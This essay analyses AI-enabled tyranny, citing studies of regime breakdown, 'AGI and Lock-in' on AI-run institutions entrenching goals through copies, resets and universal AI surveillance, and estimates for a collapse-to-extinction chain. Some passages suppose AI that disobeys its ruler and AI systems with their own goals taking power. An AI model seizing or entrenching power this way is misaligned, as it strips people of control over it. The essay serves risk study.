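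In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) studied more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies. They found that regimes most often ended through coups or changes guided by the people in power, rather than foreign conquest. Breakdown was more likely in poor countries and those with slow growth, and poverty was strongly linked to popular uprisings. A tyranny that got rich from AI would therefore lack a common cause of revolt.

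Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied succession by comparing all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012 with autocrats who left power in other ways. They summarised the work in *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority, 2016).

| What happened | Leader died in office | Leader left in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact a year later | 87 percent | 43 percent |
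| Regime intact five years later | 76 percent | 32 percent |
| Coup in the year of the change | 6 percent | 32 percent |
| New autocracy, in cases where the regime ended | 70 percent | 54 percent |

When a leader dies, the people around them have privileges to lose, so they usually quickly agree on a replacement. After Islam Karimov died in Uzbekistan in 2016, the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took over smoothly, although the constitution gave the job to the chairman of the Senate.

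These figures mostly measure whether a regime survives its leader's death, so they are largely compatible with Caplan's point that the Soviet and Chinese regimes became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Both count as survivors because their Communist parties stayed in power for decades afterwards. Their new leaders could be less brutal without losing power because, as Caplan notes in *The totalitarian threat*, keeping power had never required most of the brutality. Mirziyoyev, for example, ended most of the forced labour in Uzbekistan's cotton harvest but kept an authoritarian state. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor did find that liberalisation seldom follows soon after a leader's death, but most of their 79 autocrats ran ordinary dictatorships, which had less brutality to reduce.

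Even a small risk at each death also becomes large over a long period. The autocrats who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, so a thousand years of such reigns would include about 62 deaths. If each death brings down the regime with probability r, the chance of surviving all of them is:

(1 − r)⁶²

Frantz and Kendall-Taylor found that 6 percent of dictatorships with strong institutions, such as a ruling party, collapsed when the leader died. At that rate, the chance of surviving 62 deaths is about 2 percent. For highly personal dictatorships the figure was 22 percent, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 5 million. A regime would have to cut the risk to about 1 percent per death to have an even chance of surviving all 62. These rates come from few cases and leave out everything that could go wrong between deaths. Still, they show how a succession risk that is only a minor worry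 for a dictator's allies can add up to a huge obstacle to permanent rule.

AI could make succession a larger obstacle to permanent tyranny before making it a smaller one. A ruler who no longer needs a party can rule alone, but a party often keeps a regime in power after its leader dies. Rulers who answer to nobody also tend to fall violently. Geddes (2014) reports in *Military Rule* that insurgents, popular uprisings and invaders remove military strongmen more often than they remove juntas or civilian dictators. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011), a study of 258 rulers, found that elites accepted the ruler's son as heir when they had no experience of choosing a leader through a party. Where the ruler had risen through a party, the next one usually did too. In both situations, insiders needed a successor they could all accept.

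Autocracies born of violent social revolution lasted nearly three times as long, on average, as other autocracies, according to Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way's *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022). Years of fighting left the revolutionary regimes with a united elite, loyal security forces and few independent rivals. AI might give any ruler loyal forces and weak rivals without a revolution, but it would not obviously unite the elite.

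### An AI heir

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that AI could remove the old causes of change. It assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that an institution run by AGI could then pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, though it does not claim that this is likely.

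They consider values locked in once it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt different ones. They don't define lock-in as a state that nobody can change, because an AI ruler might be able to free its subjects but never choose to. *What is lock-in* gives a narrower definition from Riedel, in which a single AGI with stable values makes the highest-level decisions for the whole world.

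AI could help a tyranny outlast its dictator, because AI systems don't age or die. A dictator could put one in charge of the army, the police and the surveillance network, with instructions to go on pursuing the dictator's goals. Written instructions would soon become ambiguous, just as nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. But an AI could spend years discussing difficult cases with the dictator and keep a record of every answer. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into a computer, the regime could consult a copy of the dictator.

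AI might also help a regime keep its human heirs loyal. 80,000 Hours points out that better lie detection would let a regime exclude anyone who did not truly believe. Heirs who learned about the world from the regime's own AI might also have fewer doubts to hide. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that language models can entrench beliefs by learning them from people and repeating them back. They found lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in ChatGPT conversations after new versions were released. This fits their hypothesis but falls far short of showing that AI could stop a future leader like Gorbachev from having doubts.

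*AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, because most lose power for reasons other than ageing.

### Preventing errors and drift

Stored goals must not decay. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a chance p of becoming corrupted before the next check. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail:

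3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of an error falls to about 3 in a million, or about 1 in 100 million with five copies. This assumes the copies fail independently, so the regime would keep them far apart and replace any that an earthquake or fire destroyed.

Perfect storage would not guarantee that the AI's goals stayed the same, because the AI would have to keep learning in order to govern, and what it learned might change them. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest several precautions. The regime could often reset its systems to a version it had already tested. For an important decision, it could start up many fresh copies of the original AI, explain the situation to each in a different way, and let them debate and vote. Other systems could supervise the ones that had learned the most. If an argument still made the copies disagree, the regime could stop its AI from ever considering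 that argument. As a last resort, the regime could halt philosophy, science and social change altogether.

### Dominance over everyone else

Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. With AI doing all the essential work, strikes and mutinies would no longer threaten it. People would have to attack it to overthrow it, and AI systems could watch them for signs of an attack.

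Finnveden and his co-authors consider a regime that assigns every person a full-time AI watcher of roughly human ability. They estimate that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 8.3 billion people around the clock would cost about $730 trillion a year, or six times the world's current annual output. If the price fell a hundredfold, it would cost about 6 percent of that output. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the regime would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

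A regime could secure its rule in stages, first making itself stable for a few decades, then using that time to become stable for centuries. Its founders might therefore never have to decide to rule forever.

### Objections to permanent rule

The argument about dominance starts from an institution that already has "uncontested military and economic dominance", but gaining that dominance may be the hardest part. Finnveden and his co-authors think such an institution could make its AI obedient fairly easily, because it could test slowly and ban more powerful systems, but a ruler with rivals would not have those options. 80,000 Hours expects most attempts at permanent rule to fail, partly because the rest of the world would resist.

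Tyranny could also become permanent without anyone conquering the world. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rival governments could jointly build AI that enforces a compromise between them. This could help keep the peace, but a group of dictators could also use it to guarantee one another's rule.

The ruler's AI might also disobey, but that would not protect the public any more than a coup would. Finnveden and his co-authors expect that if AGI arrives and nobody can control it, AI systems with their own goals would probably rule, rather than ordinary politics returning.

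Handing power to an AI would be awkward for a dictator even if the AI were obedient. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor note that most autocrats avoid naming a successor because they fear the successor will gather supporters and remove them early. An AI able to run the state after the dictator's death could also run it before, so the dictator would have to trust it completely. Some would refuse, and their regimes would still face the problem of succession when they died.

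The dictator's wishes may also stop making sense as society changes. Suppose a ruler orders an AI to preserve the nation's traditional way of life. Four centuries later, people live twice as long and many have machines in their brains. A fresh copy of the original AI would need to learn 400 years of history before it could judge whether these changes were allowed, and its answer might depend on the order in which it learned the facts. A vote among copies would settle the question, but perhaps not as the ruler would have wanted. It is therefore doubtful that anyone could preserve a detailed vision of society. A crude aim, such as keeping one group in charge and everyone else powerless, would be much easier to preserve and would still be tyranny.

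Unforeseen faults are a more serious problem for the regime. Copies on every continent protect against floods and fires, but they all contain the same design flaws. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Finnveden and his co-authors say their main uncertainty about threats from rivals is cybersecurity, because a hack might do worldwide damage if power were highly centralised.

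Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but he considers this one of the weakest parts of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and his co-authors wrote their report partly to fill such gaps. They consider the arguments about storage and dominance solid but are less sure about obedience and drift. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it never met aliens.

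That confidence seems too high, because nobody can list every way a society might change. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its total risk of ending would have to stay below about 1 in 1.4 million a year. No engineer could demonstrate such a low risk in advance for a kind of system that has never existed. But by Ord's dark-age test, a shorter tyranny could still ruin humanity's prospects if it left people with little chance of a good future when it ended.

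More recent work has broadened the subject but not resolved this question. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) discusses AGI-run institutions alongside other ways early decisions could have lasting effects, such as much longer lives and control over what kinds of beings exist in future. These could combine. For example, a ruler who could design the next generation to be obedient would need much less surveillance.

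### Why permanence and collapse compete

A regime can't both last forever and collapse, so the probabilities of these two outcomes can't add up to more than 100 percent. If a world dictatorship has a 70 percent chance of lasting as long as humanity does, it has at most a 30 percent chance of collapsing first. A writer who argues that perfect surveillance makes permanence likely and that rotten institutions make collapse likely can't count both dangers in full for the same regime.

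The competition also affects how we should interpret evidence that tyrannies are fragile. Suppose, for illustration, that a collapse has a 5 percent chance of ending in an existential catastrophe, and that a regime that doesn't collapse has a 20 percent chance of becoming one.

| Chance of collapse | Catastrophe through collapse | Catastrophe without collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 4.5 percent | 2 percent | 6.5 percent |
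| 50 percent | 2.5 percent | 10 percent | 12.5 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.5 percent | 18 percent | 18.5 percent |

With these numbers, fragility does more good than harm, even though it makes extinction through collapse more likely. That would change if collapse were the deadlier of the two dangers, so whether to hope that a tyranny falls depends on how they compare.

### How both endings could still matter

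A single regime cannot both collapse and be permanent, but in a world of many tyrannies, some could collapse while another became permanent. The survivor might then take over what was left of its neighbours. We don't know whether AI would produce a regime that lasts or one that collapses, so it is reasonable to give some weight to both.

A tyranny could also last a very long time and then fall. Suppose it were far more stable than any modern state, with a 0.1 percent chance of collapsing each year. It would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century and a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, but it would almost certainly fall within 10,000 years. By then, its subjects might no longer have the seeds, farming skills and easily mined coal that survivors of an earlier collapse would have had, which would make the collapse deadlier.

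A regime that halted science to keep its values fixed would add another danger. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that a society that stopped progress too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. It might also fail to develop defences against nearer threats, such as a new disease.

The regime could even survive human extinction. Finnveden et al. note that an AI civilisation could survive an asteroid impact that blocked sunlight for years, because it could run on nuclear power and would not need crops. If a dictator had told an AI to preserve the state but not the population, it might keep guarding the borders after everyone inside them had starved.

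Collapse can also make it easier for a new tyrant to take power. Geddes and colleagues found preliminary evidence that democracy is less likely to follow a dictatorship that ends violently, is forced from power, or had a leader with wide personal control over policy. The fall of an AI-armed dictator could easily meet all three conditions. If only one faction still had working drones and surveillance, it could dominate the survivors more easily than the old ruler had dominated a functioning society.

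If this happened repeatedly, the collapses would make a permanent tyranny more likely. Suppose people recover from each collapse, a new tyranny always follows, and each tyranny has a 1 in 20 chance of becoming permanent. After ten rounds, the chance that one has become permanent is about 40 percent. But people could also use the time between tyrannies to make the next one harder to establish. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that the techniques that could entrench a dictator could also protect a democracy, by making its institutions resistant to every source of change except, say, votes and moral reflection.

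Finally, an attempt at permanent rule could cause a catastrophe before it succeeded. Governments can put up with an ordinary dictatorship and hope to outlast it, as the West outlasted the Soviet Union. If they believed a rival was a year away from ruling the world forever, waiting would look much more dangerous, and some might use nuclear weapons while they still could.

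## How likely the whole chain is

Nobody seems to have published a probability for the full chain from AI-driven oppression through collapse to extinction. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) maps six kinds of AI catastrophe step by step from hazard to harm but gives no probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki explain how to combine the probabilities but don't estimate any. We can still use invented numbers to see which disagreements matter most.

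### A worked example

Let D be the event that, within the next 100 years, one ruler or a group of rulers acting together comes to dominate nearly all of humanity with the help of AI. Let C be a worldwide collapse at any time after D, and X be human extinction after that collapse. The values below are illustrative.

| Link | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(D) | 1 percent | 5 percent | 20 percent |
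| P(C given D) | 5 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent |
| P(X given D and C) | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| Whole chain | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

In the middle column, for example, the probability of the whole chain is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The range for extinction is the widest because Rodriguez judged extinction unlikely but did not account for later disasters.

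To add direct killing and permanent rule, imagine 100,000 equally likely futures and use the middle values. Domination happens in 5,000 of them. Suppose that a collapse has a 4 percent chance of leading to some permanent loss other than extinction, and that a regime that never collapses has a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone and a 10 percent chance of ruling permanently. The 5,000 futures then divide as follows:

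- In 1,000 there is a collapse. Everyone dies out in 10 of these, humanity suffers another permanent loss in 40, and people recover in 950.
- In 4,000 there is no collapse. The regime kills everyone in 4 of these and rules permanently in 400, and people regain their freedom in 3,596.

That makes 454 existential catastrophes, or about 1 in 220 futures. Only 14 of them are extinctions.

Each future belongs to exactly one group, which prevents double counting. A regime that lasts 10,000 years and then collapses counts as a collapse, even if its subjects thought it was permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the possible endpoints overlap. Extinction also ends civilisation and human influence, so adding separate probabilities for all three may count the same extinction three times.

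In the next table, one number changes at a time and the others stay at their middle values. Each result is a number of futures out of 100,000.

| Number changed | Range | Extinction through collapse | All existential catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domination | 1 to 20 percent | 2 to 40 | 91 to 1,816 |
| Collapse after domination | 5 to 50 percent | 2.5 to 25 | 492 down to 378 |
| Extinction after collapse | 0.1 to 10 percent | 1 to 100 | 445 to 544 |
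| Permanent rule without collapse | 1 to 30 percent | 10 throughout | 94 to 1,254 |

The chance of extinction after a collapse has the largest effect on the probability of the whole chain, but little effect on the total, which depends mainly on how likely domination is and how likely it is to become permanent. With these numbers, a greater chance of collapse again lowers the total.

The probability of one link can be misleading by itself. If better emergency food stores prevented the 500 mildest of the 1,000 collapses, the other 500 would still include the 10 extinctions. The chance of extinction after a collapse would then double from 1 to 2 percent, even though nobody would be in more danger. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend comparing the combined probabilities before and after such a measure.

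The probability of the chain also differs from the risk that tyranny adds, because some futures in which the chain occurs might have ended in extinction without tyranny. Domination could reduce some dangers. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that fewer people would have access to biological weapons if only one power could make them. But domination could also increase other dangers, so it could raise or lower the overall risk.

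### Too few steps and too many

A detailed story often seems more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group's typical answer was more than three times as high, even though its scenario can't happen without the first group's.

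A detailed story of AI-driven collapse can seem more likely than it is because it appears to explain how extinction could happen. In one such story, a dictator takes over, the generals split, the power grid fails and a virus escapes. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has only about a 35 percent chance.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called the opposite error the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a very low probability for the whole event. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. At 50 percent each, Trump's overall chance was about 2 percent, but he won the nomination the next year.

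One surprise doesn't prove the estimate was wrong. But a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so their chance of surviving the fifth should be higher. People who make this mistake estimate each stage as if they had learned nothing from the earlier ones. They also avoid probabilities close to 100 percent and forget there may be other routes to the same outcome.

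The chance of extinction can look negligible if safeguards are assumed to fail independently. If ten safeguards each have a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is then about 1 in 1,000. But if five had already failed, something must have gone badly wrong everywhere, perhaps because of a disease that lives in the soil, and the other five would be likely to fail too. If the first has a 50 percent chance of failing, and each of the others has a 90 percent chance once those before it have failed, the chance that all ten fail is 19 percent. Estimating the chance of the whole transition directly is a useful check, and if the two answers are far apart, it is worth finding out why.

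### Why uncertainty raises the average

Multiplying three middle guesses usually gives too low an average when the guesses are very uncertain. Suppose that for each link in the example, the low value has a 25 percent chance of being right, the middle value 50 percent and the high value 25 percent. The averages are then 7.75 percent for domination, 23.75 percent for collapse and about 3 percent for extinction. If errors in the three links are unrelated, the average for the chain is:

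0.0775 × 0.2375 × 0.03025 ≈ 0.00056

That is about 1 in 1,800, more than five times the 1 in 10,000 from the middle column. The average is higher because each high value is much further from the middle value than the low value is. If the ranges were symmetrical and the errors unrelated, the two answers would be the same.

The errors in the three links' estimates may well be related. If the estimates are all low, all middle or all high together, the average rises to about 1 in 390. But AI good enough to make domination likely might also make a regime less likely to collapse. If a high estimate for domination always comes with a low one for collapse, and vice versa, the average is only about 1 in 3,800.

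These averages depend heavily on the most pessimistic guesses. More than four-fifths of the average for extinction comes from the 25 percent chance that the true value is 10 percent. Someone who thought 10 percent was absurd would get a much lower average, so it is at least as important to scrutinise the high values as the middle ones.

### Estimates by Clare, Caplan and Ord

Stephen Clare's 2024 calculation for 80,000 Hours covers stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century. It has three lines:

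- the chance that AI and other future technologies make it technically possible to entrench a regime: 25 percent;
- the chance that a leader or group tries to do so: 25 percent;
- the chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed: 5 percent.

Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003125, or 1 in 320. 80,000 Hours rounds this to 0.3 percent and gives the odds as about 1 in 330. The figure covers only lasting rule, so it leaves out a dictator who dominated the world for 80 years and then fell. It also doesn't cover collapse or extinction. Clare is very unsure of all three estimates.

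More recent forecasts suggest that the 25 percent for technical possibility may be too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Using 80 percent instead would raise Clare's total to 1 percent. But 80 percent is probably too high here, because the panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, and a permanent regime would also need machines that could police people and maintain themselves.

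Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. If the risk were the same in every century, that would be about 0.5 percent a century. This is close to Clare's figure, but Caplan made the estimate in 2008, before modern AI, and it includes regimes that eventually end.

Caplan's estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of countries doesn't decrease over the thousand years, and rises to 25 percent if only one country is left. For these figures to average 5 percent, the chance of ending up with one country can't be more than about 20 percent, assuming that a partial fall in the number carries at least the 0.1 percent risk. On this view, most of the danger comes from political unification, which is easier to observe than a future dictator's intentions.

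Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are for existential catastrophes of every kind within 100 years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate (2020) |
|---|---|
| AI not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
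| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The estimates already allow for the efforts he expects people to make against these dangers. His table has no row for human tyrants with AI, who presumably belong under "other human-made risks", which he put at 1 in 50. The total risk from tyranny could be higher than that, because a secretive regime could also make an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war more likely.

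### Surveys and forecasting panels

The closest recent figures for the early part of the chain come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June of that year. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25 percent chance that at least four of the ten largest will be classed that way by 2040, and a 5 percent chance that at least five will. These forecasts cover separate authoritarian countries and don't estimate the chance of a single world ruler.

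Experts in the same survey estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. These are not estimates of extinction risk, because killing 10 percent of people today would leave more than 7 billion alive. They also cover catastrophes with any AI-related cause, so it is unclear how much of the risk involves oppression.

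*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, gives much higher numbers. Fifty-nine people attending a meeting on existential risk estimated the chance that humanity would become extinct or permanently disempowered before 2100. The median answer was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent, with answers from 5 to 95 percent. These figures combine two different outcomes, and one respondent put extinction alone below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. People who attend such a meeting usually already think the risk is serious. One reader complained in a comment on the results that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and asked them to read memos warning of AI-enabled takeovers.

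People can argue the question through and still disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of about 120 AI researchers and 400 American voters. It covered dystopia, collapse and extinction separately, over the next decade or two. Both groups thought these outcomes were less likely than economic or ethical harms but more damaging, and voters rated them more likely than researchers did. Only 1.5 percent of the 8,000 researchers the team emailed responded, so those who did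 may not be typical.

The dystopia question described AI taking over from governments and imposing a system that most people reject. A separate question, closer to AI-driven oppression, asked whether a lead in AI could shift world power towards authoritarian countries. Nobody was asked how likely a collapse would be after either event, so the survey can't supply P(C | D). Researchers who rated an AI dystopia as very damaging also tended to rate a collapse that way, with a correlation of 0.81, but this doesn't mean they expected one to cause the other.

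In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100. The median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) gave 0.38 percent, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* The middle 90 percent of the tournament's non-zero individual estimates ranged from about 1 in a million to 37 percent, according to a comment on the 2026 survey.

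The tournament also defined extinction loosely, as a fall to 5,000 people or fewer (*How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?*, 2023). That threshold is well above Rodriguez's minimum viable population, so humanity might recover from some of these "extinctions".

### Whether such numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no comparable past cases and no such theory, so they have to rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government shouldn't impose burdensome restrictions on people who have good reason to doubt that judgement.

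It is also hard to test who is right. The typical superforecaster gave humanity a 99.62 percent chance of surviving to 2100 and the typical AI expert gave it 97 percent, so survival would favour the superforecaster's estimate by a factor of only 1.03. If humanity didn't survive, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

Success on easier questions might help identify good forecasters, but so far it hasn't settled whether experts or superforecasters are more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been resolved by mid-2025, and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, questions due by 2030 may show whether short-term accuracy carries over to forecasts five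 to eight years ahead. Even accuracy at that range would be far from showing that someone can predict the fall of a world government.

Agreement between estimates is weak evidence too. Michael Aird, who compiled a database of them, warns that many forecasters had probably seen one another's numbers. Some estimates are also much more careful than others. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* finds no single best method but recommends more structured ways of questioning experts. It also notes that researchers often cite badly made estimates when better ones exist.

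The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people can't avoid relying on probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would certainly prevent a loss of $1 billion if a coup were attempted. A government that rejects it purely because of the cost is acting as if the chance of an attempt were below 1 in 1,000. If officials write that number down, others can challenge it.

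This reply is correct, but it shows only that a decision implies a limit on the probability, not that anyone knows the probability or that 0.3 percent is a better estimate than 3 percent. Some decisions don't need an estimate. For example, a parliament could ban military AI with secret loyalties simply because no private person should command the army.

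## Whether a small chance of so great a loss should guide action

Some precautions against AI-driven oppression, such as banning secretly loyal military AI, would require little sacrifice, but others would require a lot. Extinction at the end of the chain may also be very unlikely (1 in 10,000 in the middle column of the worked example). Some philosophers argue that even such a small chance should guide action, because extinction would destroy far more than any other disaster.

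### The argument from expected value

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people believe the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion, so if 1 percent of people survived, nearly all of human history could still lie ahead.

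Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), estimated how many future lives are at stake. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, each for a century, there will be ten million billion (10¹⁶) future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. The figure would be far larger if people settled space or ran minds on computers.

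The argument needs four premises:

- The future could contain far more people than are alive now.
- Their lives matter as much as ours, and it is a great loss if they never exist.
- The importance of a danger is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss.
- Something people do now can reduce the probability.

The premise about people who never exist is the most disputed. Many people think we should help people to be happy but have no duty to create more people who would be happy. On this view, a couple who decide not to have a child have wronged nobody. Someone who takes this view can still think extinction is worse than the deaths alone, because it would end every culture and leave the work of past generations unfinished. But that extra loss does not grow with the number of possible future people, so it can't justify unlimited sacrifices.

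The premise that we can reduce the probability of extinction is especially hard to defend for tyranny. Nobody is sure which measures would make it less likely that oppression leads to collapse and then extinction, and a measure that made tyrannies less likely to collapse could make permanent rule more likely.

### Counting the living and counting future people

Suppose that international inspections of military AI would cost $100 billion in total and cut the probability of the chain by a tenth, from 10 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000.

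If only the 8.3 billion people now alive count, the inspections save 83,000 lives on average, at $1.2 million each. This estimate is generous, because the collapse might come centuries after the takeover, when everyone now alive would be dead. American government agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, and by that standard the inspections look worthwhile. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people count too, the inspections save 100 billion lives on average, at $1 each.

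The inspections are worth that price whether or not future people count. At $10 trillion, however, they would cost $120 million per life if only the living count, which is far too much, but only $100 per life if future people count too. Someone who accepts Bostrom's numbers should therefore support precautions that would be absurdly expensive for the people paying for them.

### Thorstad's challenge

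The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count in full. He still thinks Bostrom and others overstate the value of reducing extinction risk, because people saved from one catastrophe may die in the next.

*High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century has the same risk of extinction, r. If r is 20 percent, surviving the present century secures that century and an average of four more, so survival is worth five centuries, or v/r. Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so the gain is:

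f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting the risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is, because a higher risk means more danger to remove but also a shorter expected future to save. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life, which is a great deal but far less than 10¹⁶ lives.

The table applies this model to the $100 billion inspections, assuming that 8.3 billion people are alive at any time and that each lives for 100 years. The last row uses Bostrom's assumptions instead.

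| What counts, and how long humanity lasts | Lives saved on average | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 83,000 | $1.2 million |
| Future people too, with a 20 percent risk every century | 415,000 | $240,000 |
| Future people too, with a 20 percent risk this century and 0.01 percent in each later one | 830 million | $120 |
| Future people too, with a billion years of survival | 100 billion | $1 |

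Counting future people multiplies the benefit by only five if the risk stays high. The benefit becomes astronomical only if the future is safe as well as long. In the 1990s the astronomer Carl Sagan described the present as a "time of perils" that a civilisation might pass through, after which it would be much safer. *High risk, low reward* argues that this hypothesis has little support but is the best way to defend the astronomical figures. A lasting world dictatorship might make extinction less likely, but it would also remove most of what made a long future worth saving.

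The argument might be stronger if each century were more valuable than the last, for example because populations grew. Suppose value rises with the square of the number of centuries. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5 times as much as the present century if the risk is 20 percent per century, but almost 50,000 times as much if the risk is 0.2 percent. People who think humanity is in great danger therefore have less reason to expect astronomical benefits than people who think it is fairly safe.

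*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) adds that Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is less modest than it sounds. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of extinction would have to stay below about 2 in a million per century. Thorstad also reworks a well-known estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to cut biological risks by 1 percent. One version put the cost at $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. Once he allowed for a 20 percent risk of extinction per century, the cost rose to between $12,500 and $625,000. With a 1 percent risk, it hardly changed. He compares these costs with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities.

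*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, replies that nobody should be nearly certain that humanity will die out early. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humans lasting a billion years. The reply is powerful because even a small chance of a very long future greatly raises the average number of lives saved. If there is a 99 percent chance that the risk stays at 20 percent per century and a 1 percent chance that Bostrom's assumptions hold, the inspections save about a billion lives on average. But nearly all of those lives depend on Bostrom's assumptions holding, and nobody knows whether the probability of that is 1 percent or a millionth of 1 percent.

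### Tiny probabilities of enormous gains

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 percent chance of working. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket 0.1 percent less likely to work, so each one looks worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for an unimaginably long life with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

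Any theory about choices involving tiny chances of enormous gains or losses has an unattractive consequence. This can be seen in the case of a person who has a ticket for a certain good and can repeatedly swap it for a slightly riskier ticket that offers much more. On a reckless theory, a tiny chance of a big enough gain is better than any good the person could have for certain. On a timid theory, the person may at some point refuse a slightly riskier ticket, however much more it offers. The only other option is to hold that every swap is an improvement but the final ticket is no better than the first. Maximising expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, as when every additional happy life adds the same amount.

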